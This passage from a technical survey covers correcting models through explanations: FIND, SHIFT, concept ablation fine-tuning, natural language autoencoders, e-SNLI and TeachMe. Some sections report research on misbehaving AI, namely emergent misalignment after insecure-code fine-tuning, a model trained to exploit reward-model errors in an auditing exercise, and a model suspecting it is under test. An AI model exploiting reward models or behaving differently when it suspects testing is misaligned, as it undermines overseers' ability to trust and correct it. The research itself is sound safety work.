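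Dembinsky and colleagues also measured reliance directly, by showing each network the clothing without the confounder and the confounder without the clothing. Sufficiency shifted reliance towards the clothing most consistently, mainly for the squares and the strongly matched backgrounds. It was less effective against the colour cast, because the clothing is still tinted after it is cut out.

Another test measured faithfulness by altering the pixels that an explanation ranked highest and checking whether the output changed early and strongly. When the corner square matched the label 95% of the time, combining all four terms made one of the networks more accurate, less reliant on the square and much more likely to highlight the clothing. But its explanations became less faithful under every explainer. Before the correction, they had highlighted the square, which the network was using. The researchers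 conclude that training shifted the explanations towards the clothing more than it shifted the network's behaviour.

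## FIND and the switching off of features inside language models

The 2026 benchmark showed that training can change an explanation more than it changes the model. One way to avoid this is to correct something the model computes with, as EluciDebug's users did when they dragged the bars for single words. A neural network's internal values aren't labeled, so a person has to work out what each one responds to before deciding whether the model should use it. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) turned these steps into a procedure for text classifiers, and later researchers applied the same idea to language models.

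### Word clouds and a mask

The classifiers in FIND are convolutional networks with two parts. The first part has 30 filters, ten each for sequences of two, three and four words. A filter slides along the text, scores every sequence and passes on only the highest score, which becomes one feature of the text. The second part turns the list of 30 features, f, into class probabilities:

p = softmax(Wf + b).

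W holds a weight for each pair of class and feature, b holds a constant for each class, and softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

To show what a feature responds to, FIND runs the classifier on all the training texts and collects the word sequences that gave the feature its value. It displays them as a word cloud, with larger type for higher values. One cloud contains "love love", "love my" and "loves his". Ten crowd workers say which class the cloud fits, or that it could be either. If the majority's choice differs from the class that the weights favour, FIND switches the feature off with a mask, Q:

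p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b).

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Q starts with a 1 in every position, and setting a column to zeros disconnects one feature from all the classes. FIND then freezes the 27,030 numbers in the filters and retrains W and b on the original training data. With two classes, W and b contain 62 numbers. Retraining cannot bring a disconnected feature back, because Q still multiplies its weights by zero.

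Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier separates nurses from surgeons using two features, one for phrases about nursing and one for male pronouns. In a male nurse's biography, the nursing feature has the value 1 and the pronoun feature has the value 2. Each unit of the nursing feature adds 1.0 to the nurse score relative to the surgeon score, and each unit of the pronoun feature subtracts 0.8. The total is −0.6, which gives "nurse" a probability of 35%. Masking the pronoun feature raises the total to 1.0 and the probability to 73%, even before retraining.

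With CAIPI, a person corrects the explanation of one answer at a time. In FIND, a decision about one feature applies to every text the classifier handles, and 30 decisions cover all its features. But the person has to work out what each feature does across all those texts from only a word cloud.

### Three experiments with crowd workers

The first experiment tested whether people could judge features from word clouds. The researchers trained classifiers on only 500 restaurant reviews for one task and 100 product reviews for the other, so that some features would be useful and others would not. They ranked the 30 features by the workers' ratings and switched them off ten at a time. The scores are macro F1, which weights every class equally, averaged over three networks.

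| Features switched off | Restaurant reviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Ten with the best ratings | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Middle ten | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Ten with the worst ratings | 0.743 | 0.821 |

Removing features that people rated higher hurt the classifier's performance more. Removing the ten lowest-rated features produced a small gain on restaurant reviews, but this gain is well within the variation between networks, so it is weak evidence that removal helped.

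The second experiment dealt with a real confounder, gender. One task was to tell surgeons from nurses in short biographies, and the other was to detect abusive tweets. Classifiers trained on the tweet dataset tend to associate texts about women with abuse. The researchers measured bias with a false positive gap and a false negative gap. For the false positive gap, they took the difference between the overall false positive rate and the rate for texts mentioning men, did the same for texts mentioning women, and added the two differences. They calculated the false negative gap the same way, using false negative rates. They told the workers not to treat gendered words as evidence for either class.

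| Task | Who chose the features to remove | False positive gap | False negative gap | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Nobody | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Biographies | Crowd vote | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Biographies | One strict annotator | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Tweets | Nobody | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Tweets | Crowd vote | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| Tweets | One strict annotator | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

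On the biographies, the crowd removed 11.3 features on average and reduced both gaps. It kept features that responded to phrases like "his surgical expertise", which mention both gender and occupation. A single annotator then removed every feature whose prominent phrases contained a gendered word. This removed only 12 features on average but reduced the gaps further, so the choice of features mattered more than the number removed.

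The crowd's choices made the bias worse on both the tweets and a separate collection of Wikipedia comments. Many of the features the crowd kept responded to phrases that were both abusive and gendered, such as "these girls are terrible", and removing other features may have made the classifier depend more on these. The strict annotator removed 18 of the 30 features and reduced both gaps on the tweets, but macro F1 fell by 0.04. A mask can only remove a whole feature, so when a feature mixes a proper reason with an improper one, removing the improper reason also removes the proper one.

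In the third experiment, the researchers returned to the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, without headers and footers. Many of the features for atheism responded to the names of people who posted often, such as Keith and Schneider. The researchers switched off 14.3 features on average, based on the crowd's votes. Macro F1 then fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on other newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages that Ribeiro and colleagues had collected. This pattern is expected when a classifier stops using a confounder.

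The benefit was much smaller for a classifier of clothing reviews, which had no such obvious fault. Workers removed six features, including one for phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appeared in positive reviews. On music reviews, macro F1 rose only from 0.695 to 0.701. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) concluded in a later survey, *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, that FIND works better on significant faults than on subtle ones, because a summary of the whole model hides detail. Their example of a significant fault is gender bias in abuse detection, but the crowd made matters worse on that task, so even a significant fault can be hard for people to remove.

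### SHIFT and the professors and nurses

FIND is hard to apply to a language model. The early model BERT-base has 768 features just before its output layer, and Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues expected reviewing them to take too much effort. They suggested combining FIND with methods that separate mixed features. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called SHIFT that does something close to this.

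SHIFT relies on sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x).

Here x is the activation, the list of numbers at one point inside the model. Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature in x. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the sum does not capture. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises strong or numerous features. The dictionaries in this work had 64 times as many features as x has numbers. With so many features, gender and occupation are more likely to end up in separate ones.

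The method has four steps:

1. Find the features that contribute to the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
2. Have a person inspect each one and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the edited classifier further on the same data.

The first step measures how much the loss would change if a feature were set to zero. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. A single gradient underestimated the effects in the earliest layers, much as a gradient at one training image can miss the effect of a larger change to that image. The researchers therefore combined gradients from ten points between the feature's actual value and zero.

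The researchers tested SHIFT on a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The training biographies were all of male professors or female nurses, so gender predicted every label perfectly. The first step found 67 features. For each feature, they looked at the passages of general text that activated it most and the words whose probability changed most when it was switched off. They judged 55 to be irrelevant, including features that promoted female-associated language in women's biographies.

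The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. A gender accuracy of 50% would mean that the classifier's answers contained no information about gender. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
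| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen using test labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen using test labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Concept bottleneck probing, the main alternative, gives a classifier only measures of how closely a text matches each concept on a chosen list. SHIFT outperformed it on every measure and, with further training, almost matched a classifier trained on balanced data. Gender accuracy did not rise again during the further training, even though gender still predicted every label in the original biographies used for it. This suggests that the 55 features had carried most of the gender information that the classifier could easily use.

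The researchers' selection of features also compared well with one based on the test labels, which nobody correcting a real model would have. But the researchers had created the confounder themselves, so they had good reason to recognise it. They also didn't report the effect of removing 55 features picked at random, which would have been the counterpart of the arbitrary masks that exposed the problem with CDEP. The closest control was removing neurons, which helped much less even though the neurons were selected using test labels.

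### Blocking a concept during training

FIND and SHIFT remove features from a classifier that has already learned to use them. Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, instead block a concept while a language model is learning. They represent the concept as a direction v of length 1 and remove that direction from the model's activation h at each training step:

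h′ = h − (h · v)v.

For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 1), h′ is (3, 0). The later layers don't receive the concept from that point in the model, so training cannot reduce the loss by relying on it there and has to fit the examples another way. After training, the model runs without the block.

The main test concerned emergent misalignment, in which language models fine-tuned to write code with security flaws may also begin to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The code examples are equally consistent with a general tendency to cause harm and a narrow habit of writing insecure code. The researchers looked for directions with sparse autoencoders and with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. They interpreted these directions and blocked the ones that seemed to represent unwanted concepts. Harmful answers became about a tenth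 as common as after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, with no loss of performance on the code task. Two further tests used multiple-choice questions in which an unintended clue accompanied the right answer during training.

This goes beyond the professor and nurse experiment because nobody had planted the harmful tendency as a second label. It still depends on finding a direction for the unwanted concept and interpreting it correctly.

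### Features that people misread or never see

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues encountered this problem when they repeated their first experiment with recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. These needed a different kind of word cloud, made from the words that raised or lowered each feature most. On restaurant reviews, removing the ten features with the best ratings hardly changed macro F1 (0.799 to 0.798), while removing the middle ten lowered it to 0.785. The researchers suspected that the clouds did not describe the features accurately. The networks also had many redundant features, since removing 20 of the 30 lowered macro F1 by less than 0.04, so changes in this score are a weak test of the ratings.

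Sparse autoencoders also leave out some of the information in a model's activations. In Pythia-70M, the error ε(x) accounted for 1–15% of the variation in the activations, and deleting it from the main stream of information between layers severely impaired the model's performance on a grammar task. SHIFT can leave the error in place so that the classifier keeps working, but a person then can't see or remove any part of a confounder that lies in the error.

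The loss can be larger than the percentage suggests. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a language model's activations at a single layer with the output of one of the best autoencoders of the time makes the model predict text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This estimate was an extrapolation in a forum comment. Neel Nanda, another researcher, broadly agreed but replied that it is hard to find the right curve for converting prediction quality into computing power.

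Researchers may not need these dictionaries if single neurons are readable. Marks and colleagues tried SHIFT with the neurons of Pythia-70M and gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that unreadable neurons in early networks came mostly from fixable flaws in the networks' design and in the tools for studying them. He reports that ordinary architectural improvements raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of one image network from almost none to 99–100%. He extends the claim to most neurons in much larger models, but only as a working hypothesis. If he is right, people could edit neurons directly and avoid an autoencoder's error, though they would still have to interpret each neuron correctly.

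### Turning internal activity into text

A newer approach describes activations in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the second has to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training minimises

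‖h − R(z)‖²,

where h is the activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction. The trained pairs recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. Without some initial training on summaries, the descriptions sometimes turned into garbled text as the reconstructions improved. The researchers checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information lay in the ordinary meaning of the words.

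The descriptions can be edited, which is a form of explanation correction. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended the second with "rabbit", and the description of its activity between the lines already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words throughout the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house", but the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

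In another test, the system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. The model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. This is better evidence than the rhyme test because the edit did not mention odd numbers.

These edits resemble dragging a bar in EluciDebug, but they change behaviour much less reliably. When the researchers replaced the activation in Opus 4.6 with the one rebuilt from the mouse description, instead of adding the difference, the rhyme did not change. Each edit also affects only a single run and does not change the model's weights, so a lasting correction needs another method, such as changing the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the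 model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to search for training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers, which they found.

Some of the descriptions make false claims that anyone can check against the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage did not mention. False claims remained common throughout training. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring words. Only claims about the text given to the model can be checked this way, because there is no similar record of the model's reasoning.

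The researchers therefore tested such claims indirectly, by changing how much a situation resembled a test. When the prompts were more realistic, the descriptions mentioned testing less often, as expected if they tracked the model's suspicions. But the descriptions missed some clear cases. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test more often than the sampled descriptions mentioned that suspicion. This was partly because the researchers sampled only 50 positions in each long response, but even descriptions taken right beside the written suspicion did not mention it.

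An auditing exercise compared these descriptions with sparse autoencoder features, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in reward models. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, and one of the errors was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. AI agents with access to the descriptions could trace the odd behaviour to its cause without seeing the training data. Sparse features did not reliably help. They included one for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting reward models, so someone using SHIFT could have removed the chocolate feature without changing the model's aim of exploiting reward models. The descriptions also failed to mention reward models when the system producing them was trained on a later layer, although they still named individual biases.

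Other tools limit how much a describing model can make up. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. It uses one linear map at each layer to read out the concepts a model represents there. The lens filters out spurious words and, in their tests, found intermediate reasoning steps more reliably than two earlier versions of the lens.

Both Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic a year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning a poorer guide to their behaviour. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent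 to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. For descriptions in text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that one of the main difficulties is telling real claims from invented ones. Another is the amount of output needed. Describing one activation takes about 500 words and word fragments, so covering every position in a transcript becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand positions.

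## e-SNLI and the change from highlights to sentences

Correcting the sentence a language model writes to explain its answer may not change the answer. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) trained models to write such sentences. Their dataset has both highlighted words and written explanations for the same items, so researchers can compare the two directly.

e-SNLI extends SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 pairs of sentences. A model reads the first sentence of a pair, the premise, and decides whether the second, the hypothesis, follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, reproduce this item, with the highlighted words in bold:

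| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Premise | A 2-3 year old **blond** child is kneeling on a couch. |
| Hypothesis | The child has **brown** hair. |
| Label | Contradiction |
| Written explanation | The child would not have brown hair if he/she was blond. |

Crowd workers saw the label and highlighted the words they thought essential to it. They then wrote an explanation that had to contain at least half of those words, plus others to link them. The researchers checked 1,000 explanations and found an error rate of 9.6%. The rate for entailment was 19.6%, partly because workers often justified only part of the hypothesis.

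SNLI also contains confounders. "Sleeping" and "nobody", for example, occur mostly in hypotheses that contradict the premise. A network that saw only the hypotheses labelled 66 of 100 test pairs correctly, even though judging a pair properly requires its premise. A similar network that wrote explanations from the hypotheses alone got fewer than 7 of 100 right. Confounders therefore help a model much less in writing a correct explanation than in choosing a correct label. That is a good reason to ask for explanations, but a model could still write a correct explanation while using the confounder to choose its label.

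### What a sentence can say that a highlight cannot

Highlights show which words matter, but not how they are related. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a model that highlights "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors". These highlights don't show whether the model has learned that a woman is a person or that a person is a woman, but a sentence can state the direction of the relation.

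A sentence can also supply a fact that is missing from the input. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, discuss a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The right answer is "have fun", and the written explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. The question doesn't contain that fact, so it can't be highlighted. Hartmann and Sonntag point out more generally that highlights can only show how important parts of the input are, and leave out world knowledge and causes.

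Sentences can also state conditions. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) includes an example from a task about relations between people. The text is "SUBJ's husband OBJ died in 1995", where SUBJ and OBJ stand for two names, and the label is "spouse". The explanation is that "'s husband" occurs between the names, with no more than five words between them. Hartmann and Sonntag describe a method in which a program called a semantic parser turns such explanations into executable rules. The rules label new texts, and the model trains on those labels. One sentence can therefore correct a model's behaviour on many examples, provided that the parser can interpret it and the rule is good enough.

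Most written explanations are not rules of this kind, and it is harder to see how they should change a model. For highlights, the usual method adds this term to the loss:

L_exp = Σᵢ dist(aᵢ, âᵢ).

Here aᵢ is the importance a person gives to word i, âᵢ is the importance an explainer computes from the model, and dist measures the difference between them. To reduce this loss, training has to change the model that makes the prediction, even if it changes only the gradients and not the behaviour. A written explanation has no such âᵢ, so researchers usually train the model to produce the explanation as a second task, alongside prediction.

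### Training models to explain their labels

Camburu and colleagues tried two designs. In predict-then-explain, a network turns the two sentences into a list of features. A classifier uses the features to choose a label, and a separate component, the decoder, writes an explanation from the features and the label. The loss is

L = αL_label + (1 − α)L_explanation,

with α set to 0.6 because that gave the best label accuracy on validation data. In explain-then-predict, one network writes an explanation and another, which sees only the explanation, chooses the label. The researchers trained the two networks separately. A second version used attention, which lets the first network refer back to individual words as it writes.

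| Model | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.0% | – |
| Predict, then explain | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explain, then predict | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| Explain, then predict, with attention | 81.7% | 64.3% |

The researchers graded the explanations by hand on the first 100 test pairs. For predict-then-explain, they counted only the 80 pairs that the model labeled correctly. The comparison between designs is not quite even, because they selected the predict-then-explain model for its labels and the others for their explanations.

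Camburu and colleagues concluded that a model can provide explanations without losing accuracy. But about 549,000 written explanations did not improve the model's labels, which is disappointing for anyone who hoped to correct it by teaching it reasons. The model could also label a pair correctly and explain it wrongly. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from more varied sources, the predict-then-explain model labelled 57% of pairs correctly. When the researchers graded 100 of its explanations, only 1.9% of those with a correct label were right, and most were nonsense or off topic.

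### Two orders of answer and explanation

The reason lies in the order of the two steps. Let x be the input, y the answer and e the explanation. The probability of giving both y and e can be split in two ways:

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y) = p(e | x) · p(y | x, e).

The first product describes predict-then-explain and the second describes explain-then-predict. Both are correct for any set of probabilities, but a model computes only one of them directly, and which one it computes determines what effect a correction to e can have.

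In predict-then-explain, the answer depends only on p(y | x). If the label and the explanation are modeled with separate parameters, a loss on the explanation cannot change the answer. If they share parameters, as in Camburu and colleagues' model, the loss can change the answer as a side effect, by altering the shared features. But a large decoder can usually improve its explanations without changing the label scores, by learning to write better sentences from the features it already receives. The decoder was also trained with the correct label as input, not the predicted one, so the explanation loss gave the classifier itself no signal.

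In explain-then-predict, the probability of an answer is an average over the explanations that the model might write:

p(y | x) = Σₑ p(e | x) · p(y | x, e).

Suppose there are only two possible explanations, and the model writes the good one with probability q. Let g be the probability of answer y after the good explanation and b its probability after the bad one. Then

p(y | x) = qg + (1 − q)b.

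If training raises q by Δq and leaves g and b unchanged, the probability of the answer changes by Δq · (g − b). The correction therefore changes this probability exactly when g and b differ. Even then, the most likely answer may stay the same.

If g and b are equal, either the model took its answer from x and ignored e, or the two explanations led to the same label. The second can happen even if the network that chooses the label receives only the explanation. In one test pair, the premise described a doctor and her assistant looking through medical manuals, and the hypothesis was about a man eating. Three of Camburu and colleagues' models correctly labelled the pair a contradiction, but two gave worthless reasons, such as "One can not be looking and eating simultaneously". Replacing that sentence with a good explanation would still give "contradiction". The wording of an explanation often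 reveals its label, and a network given only the human explanations identified the correct label 96.8% of the time.

### A better explanation with the same answer

As an invented example, suppose the model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.70 for the pair about the blond child. It writes the good explanation, about hair colour, with a probability of 0.20, and otherwise writes that a child cannot kneel on a couch. Training on the human explanation raises the probability of the good explanation to 0.80.

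| Design | g | b | "Contradiction" before | "Contradiction" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict, then explain, with separate parameters | – | – | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Explain, then predict, without using the explanation | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Explain, then predict, using the explanation | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The explanation loss, −log q, falls from 1.61 to 0.22 in every row. In the first row, where α is 0.6, the total loss falls from 0.86 to 0.30 even though the model's answers do not change. Someone who read only the explanations would see the same improvement in all three designs, from a good reason one time in five to four times in five.

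Telling the designs apart requires a behavioural test, such as replacing the explanation and checking whether the answer changes. Current reasoning models need the same kind of test. They write before they answer, so correcting the text can affect the answer, but only experiments can show how far g and b differ.

### Testing the link between label and explanation

Wiegreffe and colleagues trained T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, to write a label followed by an explanation, then looked for a link between the two. They used e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions with written explanations. They point out that a large model could learn to do both tasks well without sharing any information between them.

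Their first test added random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If labels and explanations are linked, both should break down at about the same level of noise, and they did. On the smaller version of CoS-E, both were stable up to a noise variance of 15 and had collapsed by 20.

The second test used input gradients to find the words that mattered most for the label. When the researchers masked those words and retrained the model, the quality of its explanations fell further than when they masked random words. Likewise, masking the words that mattered most for the explanation reduced label accuracy.

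Wiegreffe and colleagues describe these as necessary but not sufficient conditions for a faithful explanation. They are right to be cautious, because two unrelated models, one labelling the pair and one justifying a label, could pass both tests. "Blond" and "brown" matter for both tasks, and enough noise would make both models fail. The tests show that the label and the explanation depend on the same parts of the input, but not that either depends on the other.

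Explain-then-predict can force the label to depend on the explanation by hiding the input from the network that chooses the label, but this has a drawback. Wiegreffe and colleagues compared networks that saw only the human explanations with networks that also saw the input.

| Dataset | Explanation only | Explanation and input |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CoS-E, three choices | 84.8% | 90.4% |
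| CoS-E, five choices | 68.6% | 80.8% |

The drawback is small for e-SNLI, whose annotators were told to write explanations that made sense on their own. In the hamburger example, however, the network would have to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" without the question. Giving it the question raises accuracy but also lets it answer without using the explanation.

### When models learn from written explanations

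Hase and Bansal write that an explanation can serve in training as a target that the model learns to produce, an extra input that it reads, or a prior that restricts the kind of model that training can find. They count the gradient penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons* as a prior. In the earlier studies that Hase and Bansal reviewed, including the one on e-SNLI, training models to produce written explanations had not improved task accuracy. They call it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model could learn to write coherent explanations without any effect on its answers.

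They therefore tested explanations as inputs on an artificial task with sequences of 20 numbers. Each sequence began with a code that stood for two pairs of numbers, followed by a 1 or a 2 that selected one of the pairs. The label depended on which number of that pair occurred more often. In one example, the code 962 stood for the pairs (80, 40) and (17, 27), and the 1 after it meant the model should count 80s and 40s. The explanation listed the code and its four numbers.

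A language model trained on 5,000 sequences without explanations scored less than 65%. It scored over 98% when it could look up explanations from training sequences with the same code. Training on ten times as many sequences without explanations raised the score only to 87%. The explanations helped so much because they contained information the model could hardly work out for itself.

The same method produced no significant improvement on e-SNLI or on two datasets about relations between people and things. With all the e-SNLI training data, accuracy was 91.1% without explanations and 91.4% with them. Hase and Bansal suggest that real datasets may fail to meet several conditions. The explanation must help the model infer something useful that it could not infer as well from the input alone, it must be relevant to other examples, and the model must be able to find and interpret it.

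Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of the horse and the source tag. In the training data, the irrelevant pair always agreed with the relevant one, so counting either pair gave the right label. In the test data, the two pairs agreed only half the time. Explanations did not make the model choose the relevant pair, even when they listed only the two relevant numbers. The model scored about 75%, probably by using both pairs. By contrast, a mask over the corners solved a similar problem on the five-by-five coloured images.

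Hase and Bansal warn against assuming that a model interprets an explanation as a person would. This model received the explanation as two more numbers at the end of a sequence. Hase and Bansal expected language models to get better at interpreting explanations as pretraining improved, so the result does not establish a limit on today's models.

In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested whether learning to write explanations makes a model rely less on confounders. They trained six models, with 140 to 774 million parameters, to give a label and then a human-written explanation. The tests included examples where known confounders pointed to the wrong answer. Training on explanations tended to help when there were few training examples and to hurt when there were many, and larger models tended to benefit more.

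Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, reached a more favourable conclusion about training models to support their answers with explanations. Both results are possible if explanation training affects answers through shared parameters, because a loss on the explanation may improve, damage or leave unchanged the features the model uses to answer.

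### Explanations in the prompt

Newer language models can also learn from a few worked examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. An explanation is then an input. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, gave four models prompts with six examples each. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, are well behind the best of 2026. These are average accuracies, with the better of two outside models as the source of the model-written explanations:

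| Task | Examples without explanations | Human explanations | Model-written explanations | Step-by-step reasoning, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 72.4% | 72.6% | 70.1% | 59.1% |
| Common-sense questions | 79.1% | 77.3% | 79.9% | 75.6% |
| Recognising sarcasm | 58.7% | – | 81.4% | 75.2% |
| True-or-false logic | 67.1% | – | 91.6% | 80.6% |
| Judging causes | 61.9% | – | 65.4% | 64.8% |
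| School mathematics | 72.4% | – | 76.8% | 80.9% |

Explanations again made almost no difference on e-SNLI, but they helped a great deal with sarcasm and logic. Some of that gain probably came from writing out reasons before answering, regardless of what the examples contained. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without examples produced over half of the gain on both tasks and the best results on mathematics.

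The content of the explanations mattered too. Dhaini and colleagues randomly swapped explanations between examples of the same task. They compared the results with those from examples that were chosen by a measure of faithfulness and kept their own explanations. With human explanations, accuracy fell by 10.6 percentage points on e-SNLI but hardly changed on the common-sense questions. Explanations from a different task lowered accuracy on all six tasks.

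Human explanations are scarce, so they are not always the best choice in practice. *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations in the prompt helped models check reports of clinical trials. With one example, human explanations worked better than automatically generated ones. But automatic generation allowed five explained examples, which worked best.

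In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) tested explanations that are closer to corrections. They gave seven models eight mathematics problems, each with a wrong solution and a correct one. Some prompts also contained a written explanation of the mistake. One explanation was that the solution had divided the calories in a bag of cookies by the number of bags in a box instead of multiplying them.

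Prompts without these accounts did better in 88% of the combinations of model, dataset and task. When the models solved new problems, the average advantage was 1.9 percentage points. The researchers also asked the models to judge other solutions and explain their judgements. Human graders rated the explanations almost equally, at 0.98 out of 2 without the accounts in the prompt and 1.01 with them.

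GPT-4 wrote the accounts, so the experiment doesn't show that a person's corrections would be equally redundant. The prompts also kept the correct solutions with all their steps, so a model could work out what had gone wrong by comparing the incorrect solution with the correct one. It could not have done this from a corrected final answer alone.

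## TeachMe, Hippo and people who correct written reasoning

TeachMe, a question-answering system from the Allen Institute for AI, writes an argument for each possible answer and gives the answer whose argument scores highest, so its answer depends on its written explanation. Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark (2022), in *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems*, wanted to let people teach the system by correcting its reasons, and they cite Teso and Kersting's work on XIL as having the same goal. In TeachMe, though, people correct statements instead of highlighted words or pixels.

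The system answers a question in four steps:

1. Turn each possible answer into a statement, such as "A magnet can attract a penny" and "A magnet cannot attract a penny".
2. Have a language model with 11 billion parameters write premises from which each statement would follow.
3. Ask the same model whether each premise is true, and discard the argument if it answers no.
4. Score the remaining arguments and choose the statement with the best one.

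In the researchers' example, TeachMe answers that a magnet can attract a penny, because magnets attract magnetic metals and a penny is made of magnetic metal. When the user adds that a penny is made of copper, TeachMe gives the same answer, but now relies on the premise that a magnet can attract copper. The first correction has exposed a second mistake, and the answer changes only after the user marks that premise as false.

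TeachMe stores both corrections in a memory, a list of English sentences, and never changes the model's weights. When someone asks a new question, a standard search algorithm retrieves up to five stored sentences that share words with it, and the model receives them as extra input. For each retrieved sentence, the model must write an argument that begins with it, so that none is ignored. The model also writes one argument that can begin any way. A later question about a copper pan would retrieve "A magnet cannot attract copper", which the model could use as a premise.

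Dalvi Mishra and colleagues call these explanations faithful because the choice of answer follows from the arguments. That is true of the last step, but readers can't tell from an argument why the model wrote a premise or accepted it as true.

### What the teaching achieved

The researchers first simulated the user, as Teso and Kersting had done for CAIPI. Their program worked through the training questions of two datasets, OBQA and QuaRTz. Whenever TeachMe gave a wrong answer, the program added the key fact from the dataset's explanation to the memory. The table gives accuracy on separate test questions.

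| | OBQA | QuaRTz |
|---|---|---|
| The model answering directly, without arguments | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| TeachMe before teaching | 72.6% | 73.6% |
| TeachMe after teaching | 77.0% | 75.9% |

Adding the key facts for all the training questions, including those TeachMe had answered correctly, would have raised accuracy by only about one more percentage point.

The simulated user did nothing after a correct answer because it was assumed that the reasoning was correct too. The user therefore never corrected answers that were right for the wrong reasons, which XIL was designed to address. Such answers occurred on OBQA, where 74 test answers changed from wrong to right after teaching. The researchers examined 50 of them. In 12 cases, the search had retrieved an irrelevant fact that shared words with the question, and the model had built an incoherent argument around it. In another 10, the fact was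 only remotely related. The number of correct answers rose by just 22 out of 500, so about 52 answers must have changed from right to wrong.

Most of TeachMe's remaining errors were retrieval failures. In 27 of the 50 wrong answers that the researchers examined, the necessary fact was in memory but TeachMe failed to retrieve it. In another 12, the fact was missing from memory. In the other 11, the model reasoned badly from the fact or gave a good argument too low a score.

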